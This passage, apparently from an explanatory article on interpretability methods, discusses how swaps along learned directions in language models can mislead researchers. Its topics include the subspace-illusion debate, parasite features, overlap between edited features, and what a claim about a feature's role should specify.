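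The dilemma in the paper's title is that researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that the model represents nonlinearly, but if they allow any map, a good fit is no longer evidence. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how complex the map should be.

One reply is that a map may exist even if no one can learn it from limited data. On the task with two pairs of objects, the researchers tried an algorithm that only stores the first object, and accuracy stayed at about 50% even with a nonlinear map. They suspect the map was too small. A learned map may also fail on new inputs. Accuracy was low when the test sentences used names absent from training. The maps did work on new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary held-out test set is not strict enough to reveal this failure.

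Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and its strange consequence that, in a minimal sense, such a network implements every algorithm for its task. They reply that implementing an algorithm is not enough to explain behaviour, because a good explanation should also predict what the system will do with unfamiliar inputs. If a child solves the pairs task with shapes and faces because she represents sameness in general, she should also solve it with arrows, provided she can tell up from down. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where the network represents each variable.

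Generalisation is an especially useful test for gates, because the same setting should work with content that was not used in the search. A map that had memorised how to handle London and Rome should fail on Madrid. The two fixed settings of the text-or-memory direction passed an even stricter test, because a map that can set only one number along a fixed direction has little opportunity to supply the answer.

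### The subspace illusion

Restricting the search to linear directions doesn't remove the problem entirely. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues showed how a swap along one direction could work through a pathway that the model does not normally use. They illustrated it with a network that takes a number x, computes three hidden values and returns x:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The output doesn't depend on h₁, although h₁ varies with the input. It does depend on h₂, but h₂ is zero for every input, so normally only h₃ carries the number to the output. Suppose the recipient has x = 1 and the donor has x = 5. Swapping in the donor's component along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the recipient's hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. This is the donor's number, even though h₃ hasn't changed, because the swap turned the difference in h₁ into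 a nonzero h₂.

They found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small, in the layer-8 MLP, which earlier research had found to contribute little to the name task. The measure was how much a swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name over the wrong one, where 100% removes the preference on average:

| What the researchers swapped | Fall in preference | Wrong name given |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer-8 MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
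| Learned direction in that MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the part that the MLP's output weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that later weights ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Removing the ignored part took away most of the effect in the MLP but little of it in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues conclude that, of the two directions, only the residual-stream one is faithful to the model's computation.

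Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test can reject a faithful direction. In the toy network, the obviously faithful direction is h₃, or (0, 0, 1). The part of it that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping with that vector changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would classify h₃ as an illusion. More generally, inputs can make activations vary in directions that later weights map to zero, and a faithful representation may include some of that variation.

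But their calculation depends on leaving the shortened vector at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length one, the swap gives 5 again. Rescaling removes the apparent illusion here, although according to the reply it should make the illusion larger. The misleading direction also gives 5 after rescaling, because the toy network's output reads only one direction. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect and h₃ only 20%. The test therefore can't identify the faithful direction in this toy network with or without rescaling. It may be more informative in GPT-2 small, whose MLP output weights read up to 768 directions.

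Wu and colleagues also regard 4.2% wrong names as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues prefer the logit measure because three components that each reduced the preference by about half could together change the answer. This disagreement doesn't affect the most informative comparison. Swapping the whole MLP slightly helped the model, while swapping one direction inside it moved the answer the other way. This is good evidence that the direction can control the answer without being how the model usually determines it.

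### Parasite features

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to pathways that a model uses for something else. A parasite feature joins a direction that distinguishes the inputs to a causally unrelated direction that changes the output. For example, they looked for a variable that makes a verb singular after a masculine subject and plural after a feminine one, as in "The woman next to the counter are". No competent model of English follows this rule. But they could make the subject's gender control the verb in Pythia-1B by swapping values using a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates. Rotation alone had a weaker effect.

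The same method found a more plausible variable in Llama-3.1-8B, for whether an addition requires carrying a one. With 27 + 64 as the recipient and 18 + 11 as the donor, a successful swap changes the answer from 91 to 81, as if there were no carry. However, deleting the two dimensions the method found reduced the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so ordinary addition seems to depend on them very little. Other components could have compensated for the deletion and hidden some of its effect, and the model might still represent the carry nonlinearly.

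Sutter and colleagues also moved activations to points throughout the two-dimensional space and plotted the outputs. For a parasite feature, the two classes of input differ along one diagonal, while the output changes along the other. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, singular and plural inputs already lie in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.

A researcher searching for a gate could make the same mistake. Suppose one direction encodes the instruction to trust the text, but no later layer uses it. Another direction selects between text and memory, but it normally responds to something else, such as how confident the text sounds. A learned direction could combine the two, and swapping its value between prompts with different instructions would change the answer from Paris to London. The researcher would have found a real selector but would be wrong about what normally sets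 it. Plotting the natural activations alongside the effects of edits could reveal the error.

### When an edit affects several features

A feature can also appear to play both roles when an edit changes two features at once. Suppose a content direction for Rome has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with a gate direction, and the gate opens when its value rises by 2. Adding the Rome direction at strength 5 raises the gate's value by 1.5, which is not enough to open it. Adding it at strength 10 raises the value by 3, so the gate opens. A researcher might then conclude that the Rome feature is both a content feature and a gate.

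Assuming that features combine linearly, Miller and colleagues derived an upper bound on how far a model's output after such an edit can be from its output after an isolated edit. The squared error due to the edit can grow with the square of the edit's strength and with the squared overlaps between features. To reduce the overlaps, they trained a sparse autoencoder with a penalty for features that were not perpendicular, then fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B around it. The model's accuracy on mathematics problems did not differ significantly from that of a version without the penalty. However, the roles that features play in the fine-tuned model might differ from their roles in the original.

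A researcher who already has both directions can run a simpler check by removing the Rome direction's component along the gate direction and repeating the edit. If the edit still moves the answer towards Rome when the gate is open but no longer opens a closed gate, the overlap between the two directions explains the apparent second role.

### What a claim about a role should specify

A claim that a feature is a gate or content should specify the site, the task, the donors, the output measure and the range of strengths. The table shows why each matters and fills in the details for the direction that selects between text and memory in the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

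| Detail | Why it matters | Text-or-memory direction |
|---|---|---|
| Site | In GPT-2 small, directions in the layer-8 MLP and the residual stream had very different effects | Residual stream after layer 16, at the last position |
| Task | Another question may use the same feature differently | Questions where a supplied text contradicts a remembered fact |
| Donor distribution | A map that works on familiar names can fail on new ones | Training pairs that differ only in the instruction; no donors in the main test |
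| Output measure | One swap in GPT-2 small reduced the preference by 46.7% but produced the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases | Printed answers, with 83% of questions right at both settings |
| Range of strengths | Strong edits can affect overlapping features | Two values, 6 and −6 |

The task entry should also include the downstream computation and whether the edit affects other tasks. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure this with a score that could be adapted to single features. The score is the damage an edit does to the target task, capped at 1, minus the average damage to other tasks, counting any improvement as zero. An edit that removes 90% of performance on the target task and an average of 50% on the others would score only 0.4.

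The donor entry should list which properties of the donor and recipient matched, which varied and which the search didn't cover. Logits and printed answers are both useful output measures, because a consistent change in the logits may leave the answer the same. The range of edit strengths should include the feature's natural values, so that readers can tell whether the model ever produces the edited state on its own.
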